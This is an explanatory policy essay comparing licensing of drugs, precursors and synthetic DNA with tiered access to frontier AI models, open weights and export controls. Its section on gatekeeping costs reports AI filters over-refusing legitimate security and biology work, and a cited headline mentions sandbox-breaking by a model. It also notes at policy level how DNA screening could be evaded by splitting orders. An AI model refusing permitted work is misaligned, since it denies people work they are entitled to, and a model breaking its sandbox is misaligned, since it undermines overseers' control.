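American law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules. Only approved researchers can handle drugs in Schedule I, such as heroin. Most of the others require a prescription, with looser refill rules for drugs with less risk of abuse. Pharmacists in some states can sell a few Schedule V medicines without a prescription. A doctor judges whether a patient needs the drug and a pharmacy supplies a limited amount, so patients don't apply for a licence. Instead, doctors and pharmacies register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), keep records, and can lose their registration.

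Some cold medicines contain pseudoephedrine, which people can use to make methamphetamine. Under a federal law signed in 2006, American shops keep these medicines behind the counter, check identification, log each sale and limit how much a customer can buy. A few states also required a prescription.

Lists of controlled chemicals need constant revision because illegal manufacturers can switch ingredients. The European Union's drugs agency, EUDA (2026), reports that nine more precursors came under EU control on 18 September 2026. Eight of them are linked to four synthetic stimulants. The agency had assessed the chemicals in 2025, so manufacturers had at least eight months before the new controls took effect.

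### Screening for synthetic DNA

Laboratories often order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, and some have benchtop machines that print it. A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If a sequence looks worrying, the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make it, according to Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Ordinary orders need little justification, but worrying ones need a good explanation, and the supplier refuses some of them.

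American screening of DNA and RNA orders began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, after which private groups developed screening software for suppliers. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the first attempt to make screening a condition of public funding, under which scientists with federal life-sciences funding would have to buy from suppliers that screened. A year later, an executive order required agencies to revise or replace the framework.

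The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after that order's deadline. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a much stricter system. Federally funded scientists will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and run all but the shortest orders through screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The machines must block any job that verified software hasn't authorized, apart from limited offline use.

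Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. One person's violation can also count against their whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to supervise purchases. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill, S. 3741, that would direct the Commerce Department to require gene-synthesis providers to carry out screening whoever their customers are. The House has a similar bill. Neither had become law by mid-November 2026, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027. The Senate bill calls screening a "stopgap" that would reduce risk in the short term.

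Europe is at an earlier stage. Health ministers first debated a proposed Biotech Act, which would control some synthetic sequences, in June 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*). In its opinion on the proposal, the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, recommends that the final law borrow from the rules on drug precursors and require a licence to receive dangerous products (EESC, 2026).

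Specialists have already found weaknesses in the American policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays several reported in the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warns that an attacker could divide an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones, and that people can modify DNA without synthesizing it from scratch.

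Complete coverage may not be realistic. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80 per cent screened and nine in ten of those caught a dangerous order, 72 per cent of suppliers would stop it. An attacker who picked suppliers at random would then succeed 28 per cent of the time on the first attempt, and about 63 per cent of the time within three attempts.

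That calculation assumes nothing happens after a supplier refuses. If the supplier tells the police, the attacker may never get a second attempt, so reporting could matter as much as refusal. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers are lax, since an attacker who knew would go straight to one.

### What happened when governments restricted methamphetamine ingredients

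The most detailed evidence on whether controls like these work comes from methamphetamine. In mid-1995 the DEA shut down two large suppliers of the drug's chemical precursors, and *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) measured the effects.

| Measure | Change after the action | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its earlier level within 18 months |
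| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55 per cent. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

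The action clearly disrupted the market. Prices, hospital admissions and arrests all changed at about the same time, so coincidence is unlikely. If admissions halved at once and then recovered steadily over 18 months, the action prevented about as many as would normally occur in four and a half months. That is a large benefit from one intervention, but it ended when the market recovered. The thesis *Precursor to crime* notes that Dobkin and Nicosia used data only from California, so the benefit may have been different elsewhere.

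*The War on Drugs* (2009), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cites the study as evidence that Americans got little in return for losing easy access to cold medicine. The study cannot show this, because the government had acted against suppliers, not pharmacy customers.

Later research on pharmacy sales gives the blog more support. Dobkin, Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg found that limits on over-the-counter sales cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 per cent. They found no change in consumption or drug-related arrests, which suggests that users switched to supplies from out of state. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found no evidence that a prescription requirement affected the price of methamphetamine. They concluded that such laws can reduce the number of small laboratories but probably won't change how much people use. Fewer home laboratories would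 still be worthwhile, because they can catch fire and expose neighbours and children to toxic fumes.

Some of the replacement supply came from abroad. *Narcotics Anonymous members in recovery from methamphetamine use disorder* describes large-scale smuggling from Mexico after the United States limited pharmacy sales. In the Czech Republic, where small producers had dominated the market, *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found no clear improvement in arrests or non-fatal poisonings after the government regulated precursors. Organized criminals and foreign nationals became more involved.

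The economist D'Este reads the American evidence differently, linking methamphetamine laboratories to crime in a working paper and crediting the pharmacy limits with halting the epidemic's growth. The disagreement is partly about what would have happened without the limits, since level consumption counts as a success only if it would otherwise have risen.

The drug schedules are hard to judge for the same reason. According to Midgette and Reuter (2024), American overdose deaths have roughly doubled every eight years for four decades, about a 32-fold increase, and changes in policy have had no visible effect on the trend. The schedules haven't prevented a disaster, but selling every drug freely might have done even more harm.

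### Why drug markets are a severe test

Drug controls have to work against an industry with millions of customers who buy every week, so anyone who finds a new source of ingredients can make a lot of money. A person who wants to build one bomb or release one pathogen has no such industry behind them. They may know nobody who could help, and each enquiry risks a report to the police. A lone attacker would therefore probably find similar controls harder to get around than the drug trade's rapid recovery after 1995 suggests.

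Success also means something different for drugs and pathogens. Halving methamphetamine admissions for a few months is useful even if the market recovers, because every admission avoided is a benefit. Delaying a pandemic attack by four months helps only if the attacker gives up, the police find them or a defence becomes available in the meantime.

There is little direct evidence on rare attacks. When the European Union replaced its 2013 rules on explosives precursors, it concluded that they had helped to reduce the threat from these chemicals but hadn't adequately prevented criminals from getting them. This is an official judgement, and the new regulation contains no estimate of how many bombings the old rules prevented. It called for an evaluation by February 2026, but none appears to have been published.

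A rule's effect on bombings would be hard to measure even in a careful evaluation, because bombings are rare. If a country had one every two years on average, a rule that halved the rate would take decades to produce a clear difference. Biological attacks are rarer still. For pathogens and synthetic DNA, researchers can usually measure only whether the controls work as intended, for example by placing test orders and counting how many suppliers notice. These tests don't measure how many attackers the controls stop.

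### Who pays for the controls

Gammack, an executive in the DNA-synthesis industry, writes that screening delays some orders and occasionally forces a company to turn away business, while a competitor that skips it may win the sale. He wants Congress to make screening mandatory. His company would benefit if its competitors had to pay for screening too, but his account is plausible because voluntary rules do put careful firms at a disadvantage.

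Universities and the government also face more work. Esvelt expects the new American policy to greatly increase the workload of biosafety officers, while Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST has the money to do everything the policy requires. If NIST approves screening software slowly, scientists could wait longer for harmless DNA. Monrad and colleagues' goals include cheap and easy access for legitimate customers.

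Delay can weaken security too. Homeland Security News Wire reports that some legitimate researchers bypass the rules for transporting biological material because the paperwork slows their work. When they do, the authorities lose a record of where a dangerous sample is, and inspectors find it harder to tell legitimate researchers from smugglers.

Strict rules in one country may send customers to another, as seems to have happened with methamphetamine, and Gronvall notes that the American DNA policy has no force abroad. Hopkins (2026) is more optimistic in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, arguing that foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet American standards, so screening could spread without a treaty. This might work well for large companies that sell worldwide, but a supplier with no American customers would have no reason to change. Hopkins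 also warns of regulatory capture.

### What tiering depends on

These systems work in large part because medicines and explosives precursors get used up, so someone who loses a licence can't legally buy more and will eventually run out. Pathogens are harder to control because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample. An inventory may reveal a missing vial, but it won't reveal a second stock grown from its contents. This is one reason to control who enters the laboratory as well as what is in the freezer.

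Controls are easier to enforce when there are few suppliers. Closing just two suppliers disrupted the methamphetamine market in 1995, but the effect wore off as other sources replaced them. Benchtop synthesizers could similarly weaken DNA screening by letting each laboratory make its own DNA. New machines must get authorization for each job, which keeps an outside check on them, much as Bostrom's proposal to supply DNA synthesis as a service would. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back older machines but doesn't require it.

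Sales also have to leave records that someone can combine. Each time a licensed customer buys a restricted chemical in the European Union, the seller writes the amount on the licence, so the next seller can see earlier purchases. But a DNA supplier that receives one harmless-looking part of an order split among suppliers may have no way to know about the rest.

Tiering is least burdensome when a weaker product meets most people's needs. A dilute chemical may clean a surface well enough, so the public loses little when the strong version requires a licence. But a scientist testing a vaccine against a live virus may have no safer substitute. In that case, the authorities have to judge the person and the purpose, which takes longer and is easier to get wrong.

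Finally, an authority must be able to withdraw permission. European licences and American laboratory approvals expire within three years, so a bad decision doesn't last indefinitely even if nobody notices it. Steph Guerra of RAND has proposed extending tiered access from materials to information, by letting only legitimate scientists use the biological datasets that would most help an attacker. Axios notes that restricting public data risks slowing scientific progress. Revoking access to a dataset would also be less effective than revoking access to a chemical, because the scientist may already have a copy of the data.

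## How tiered access to AI works, and where the comparison fails

In 2026, AI companies began building access tiers for their most capable models. A company can put filters between the model and the user, then loosen them for people it has checked, but it can't dilute the model itself the way a manufacturer dilutes a chemical.

### One model under two names

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, but its filters block most biology research and high-risk hacking tasks, such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) and writing exploits (working attacks on software flaws). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that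 one of Anthropic's Opus models answers blocked requests instead.

Mythos has looser filters, and only approved users can use it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three tiers the company introduced in October for security work.

| Tier | Who may apply | Main checks | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organizations | Photo identification or business registration | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws |
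| Red Team | Organizations, for up to 75 people | Evidence of past testing work, stricter account security | Penetration testing and exploit writing, with the system owner's permission |
| Specialized | Organizations, for up to 25 people | In-depth review with the US government | Testing critical systems such as power grids and bank-transfer networks |

Anthropic verifies identities, but it relies partly on organizations' own statements about their security, such as that they run background checks on staff. Even approved users may not use the models for extortion, physical damage or mass destruction of data. The company keeps conversations with Mythos for 30 days to look for misuse, although some customers are exempt. It can also narrow or withdraw a user's access.

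Some customers benefit from Mythos without direct access to it. Anthropic's Claude Security product uses Mythos 5.2 to scan a company's code for flaws, and corporate customers can use it without joining the programme. An approved security firm can also apply to use Mythos for clients, who receive only the results. These arrangements spread much of the defensive benefit while fewer people control the capability, much as a laboratory can order DNA without owning a machine that makes it.

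### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI delayed its Astra model after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Ordinary users now get GPT-6 Astra with standard safeguards. People who need more access for security work can apply to Daybreak, which has two tiers, Blue and Red.

OpenAI lets both individuals and organizations apply for Blue, and may ask about their identity, security experience and planned work. Approved users get fewer refusals for defensive tasks, but mostly on older or smaller models. Blue makes no difference to GPT-6 Astra unless the user's organization also has approval for Red, which is for businesses doing advanced security testing. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that the Red model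 introduced in August could find previously unknown flaws and build attacks that combine several of them. A still more specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval.

An independent researcher can apply to use Anthropic's newest model with reduced filters, but generally not OpenAI's. OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That criterion is more about benefit than risk, and probably favours a large company over an equally trustworthy but unknown researcher.

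For biology, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate family of models with two tiers. The Discovery tier supports everyday work such as reviewing papers and planning experiments. The Research tier has the stronger models and requires further approval. Applicants must verify their organization and explain their research, and may use the models only for internal work. When the models launched in April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) named Amgen and Moderna among the first customers.

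A third programme loosens the safeguards on OpenAI's general models for vetted biology organizations. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a purpose that fits the institution's mission and asks for controls against dangerous insiders. Customers must report misuse within 24 hours, the same deadline European chemical sellers have for reporting suspicious purchases. But the FBI's account of the anthrax letters suggests that a researcher at a respected institution who hides a harmful purpose would be hard to catch. A related programme, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, still blocks answers associated with weapons, even for approved users.

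Anthropic developed its own life-sciences programme with the US government. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported in September that the first participants had enrolled, and scientists can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

| Feature | Licensed chemicals and pathogens | Hosted models | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before access | Licence, registration or proof of profession | Identity, organization and purpose | None, once anyone can download them |
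| Record of use | Sales, transfers and stock | The provider can log every request | No central record |
| Withdrawal | The authority revokes permission | The provider closes the account | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Running out | Chemicals get used up, but pathogens can multiply | The service stops, though users keep earlier answers | Never, and copying costs almost nothing |
| Weaker version | Dilute chemicals | The same model with stricter filters | Users can remove the restrictions |

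A hosted model is in one respect easier to supervise than a chemical. A shop can't see what a customer does with a chemical after buying it, but a model's provider can see each step of a project as the user asks for help with it. This advantage is smaller if the customer is exempt from data retention, or splits the project among several providers so that each sees only part of it, as an attacker might split a DNA order.

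Released weights fail on every row. Their closest physical counterpart is a pathogen, because someone who has a little can grow more, but that requires a laboratory and careful transport, while anyone can send a model across the world from their desk.

A licence can forbid misuse of an open-weight model, but it doesn't let the developer disable copies that people have already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's terms prohibited it. A court may be able to punish a company that breaks such terms, but the company's copy would still work.

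### How soon a tier expires

Tiered access also differs from most physical controls because someone else may publish an equivalent model. A closed model first completed The Last Ones, the UK institute's simulated 32-step attack, in April 2026. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, one should have done the same between August and November.

It happened slightly sooner. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at the attack, well below the best closed models' rate, and no published test appears to show an open-weight model matching the closed models' rate by the end of November. The lag is therefore less than four months for an attack that works occasionally, and at least seven months for one that usually works. Occasional success may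 be enough for a criminal who can try many poorly defended networks.

Anthropic did not expect its restrictions to last. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* reports that in June the company wrote that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's first access programme for Mythos, began in April with a small group of partners.

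Tiered access gives defenders time to prepare, but admitting them slowly uses up that time. Anthropic opened the wider three-tier programme on 6 October (*Project Glasswing*, 2026), ten weeks after Kimi K3's weights came out. In the meantime, other security teams could apply for reduced filters on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* described putting Mythos into existing defensive tools. But many defenders got direct access to the strongest models only after an open-weight model had completed the attack.

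The value of a head start depends on how fast people fix the flaws they find. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. If an organization fixes a fifth of its remaining flaws each month, about 41 per cent remain after four months and 21 per cent after seven. If it fixes only a twentieth each month, about 81 per cent remain after four months and 70 per cent after seven, so most are still unfixed when attackers get a similar model.

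Early access shows some sign of working. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Help Net Security that each round of scanning Firefox with a new Claude model in 2026 had left fewer and subtler bugs. Yet by Mozilla's measures, Mythos 5.2 was about twice as good at finding flaws as Mythos 5.1. This evidence is a customer's endorsement, not a controlled test, but it suggests defenders need a new head start with each generation of models, because a better model will find flaws the last scan missed.

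The timing looks worse for biology. If open-weight models took four to seven months after Mythos 5.2's release to match its biology skills, they would catch up between March and June 2027, before the American rules on synthetic DNA take full effect in October. These dates are illustrative, because the lag was measured for hacking and could be much longer in biology. Still, an access tier that lasts half a year protects people from a pandemic only if governments use that time to finish another safeguard.

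### What gatekeeping costs

Many defenders have found that the leading models often refuse their requests, according to Axios. The Hugging Face investigation was an extreme case, but everyday security work can look like an attack too.

Anthropic's early filters seem to have been much too broad, judging by its own figures. It estimated that Fable 5.1 would interrupt programmers for security reasons about 60 per cent less often than Fable 5 did at first, and security blocks fell by about another 60 per cent with Fable 5.2. If both figures applied to the same work, only about 16 per cent of the original interruptions would remain. Part of the fall came from Anthropic's decision to let users look for software flaws with Fable 5.1. But the company says its protection is still robust, and if so, most of the original blocks were unnecessary.

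Verification can be quick. In an early case, a security researcher wrote in the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) that Claude blocked them in the morning and they had approval that afternoon. Anthropic now aims to answer Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, but says that demand has slowed Red Team approvals. A two-week wait is tolerable for planned testing but too long for someone responding to an attack.

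New and small organizations face higher barriers. A testing firm without a recognized accreditation or similar proof can join Anthropic's Red Team tier only if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and can document recent work. These requirements are a sensible way to exclude shell companies, but they also exclude competent firms that opened less than a year ago.

Biologists have waited longer for access than security teams. In August, Anthropic was still limiting researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models while it set up the life-sciences programme. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Nobody appears to have measured how much research these delays prevented, so it is hard to say whether the filters do more good than harm.

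### The order of June 2026

A government can also suddenly change who is eligible. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that the requirement covered foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

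Access returned in stages. The government first approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations, and Anthropic had restored Fable 5 by 3 July, according to HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026).

The shutdown showed how completely access to a hosted model can be revoked. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's objection that the government had enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. The European chemical rules, by contrast, list the grounds for refusing a licence and allow appeals.

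A July commentary in Lawfare argues that American providers lost trust because of the order and will struggle to regain it, even though the government reversed the order. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its model as free from the risk of export controls. Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". Both companies were promoting their own products, and their statements don't show how many customers switched. Any customers who switched went from a service that its provider could monitor to models that nobody can recall, which is the opposite of what a tiered system needs.

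### Who decides who qualifies

AI companies make most of the decisions about access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that competitive advantage in security used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depends on access to models. A company that Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the new application. OpenAI's biology terms let it suspend a customer at its sole discretion and without a refund.

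The blog post *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* compares these checks with the ones banks run on their customers. The comparison fits identity checks, but the law sets what banks must check and makes them liable if they ignore wrongdoing, whereas AI companies have largely written their own rules for who gets access.

The US government has the most influence over which foreign institutions qualify. Anthropic had earlier extended Project Glasswing to more than 15 countries, but in September it could offer Mythos 5.1 only to American organizations while it discussed wider access with officials. Officials still help review every application for the Specialized tier. OpenAI has a special plan for biology laboratories at American universities, but its rules include no equivalent for laboratories elsewhere, which would have to apply through an institutional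 contract.

Other governments have to negotiate for access. Wondrasek's *Anthropic's Two-Tier AI Strategy and the Governance Questions That Follow* reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency spent weeks bargaining with Anthropic. The account comes from a software company's blog and needs confirmation, but the problem is real, because a hospital in a country outside the programme can suffer an attack just as easily as one in a country inside it.

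### Bringing open weights into the tiers

Tiered access to a hosted model doesn't prevent someone else from publishing the weights of an equally capable model, so several proposals would extend tiered access to open weights.

One option is to publish a model's weights after a delay. Suppose developers had to wait 12 months after the first closed model of equal ability. An open-weight developer that was four months behind would hold its model for another eight, tripling the time defenders have. The main objection is that one developer who refuses to wait ends the delay for everybody. A fixed delay may also end before defenders are ready. Tying release to a milestone, such as repairing the flaws the model can find in widely used software, would solve this problem but might let slow organizations postpone a release indefinitely.

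Another approach is to publish only models that fall below a danger threshold. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call for shared standards with stricter conditions for more advanced models. They criticize OpenAI for judging gpt-oss against other available models, because that baseline keeps changing. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. This illustrates the main objection to voluntary thresholds, that one company can still publish a model another would consider too dangerous.

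Özcan and colleagues also suggest that some weights might eventually go only to verified users for approved purposes. This would suit a vaccine laboratory that can't send its data to an outside provider. But the weights could leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did within a week. If each approved organization had a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 per cent with 20 organizations and above 99 per cent with a thousand. Such a tier could work for a few well-guarded laboratories, but it couldn't replace public access.

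Mandatory testing of both open and closed models, which Amodei supports, would at least identify dangerous models before release. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI is a partial precedent. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code advises developers of both kinds to adopt core safety measures before release and acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor afterwards. The main objection, as Amodei accepts, is that testing would have to be global. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Washington and Beijing were both considering restrictions that could affect Chinese open-weight models. That makes joint rules slightly easier to imagine, but Washington's aim was to protect American investment, not to keep dangerous capabilities off the internet.

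Finally, governments could use export controls. Khawam argues that these can still reduce the risks from open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. Possible chokepoints include unpublished weights, hosted services and the chips that run the largest models. Controlling the weights would force developers to check every customer. According to an article in Just Security, this would destroy the core of open access and do little about misuse at home. The June order showed how disruptive control of a hosted service can be. Chips are physical goods with few makers, so they most resemble the materials that governments already license.

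A later Just Security article says that controls on chip-making equipment still impose real costs and delays, but that export controls probably can't do more than buy time once open-weight development has spread around the world. Chip controls are also least effective against small models, which run on hardware that people already own.
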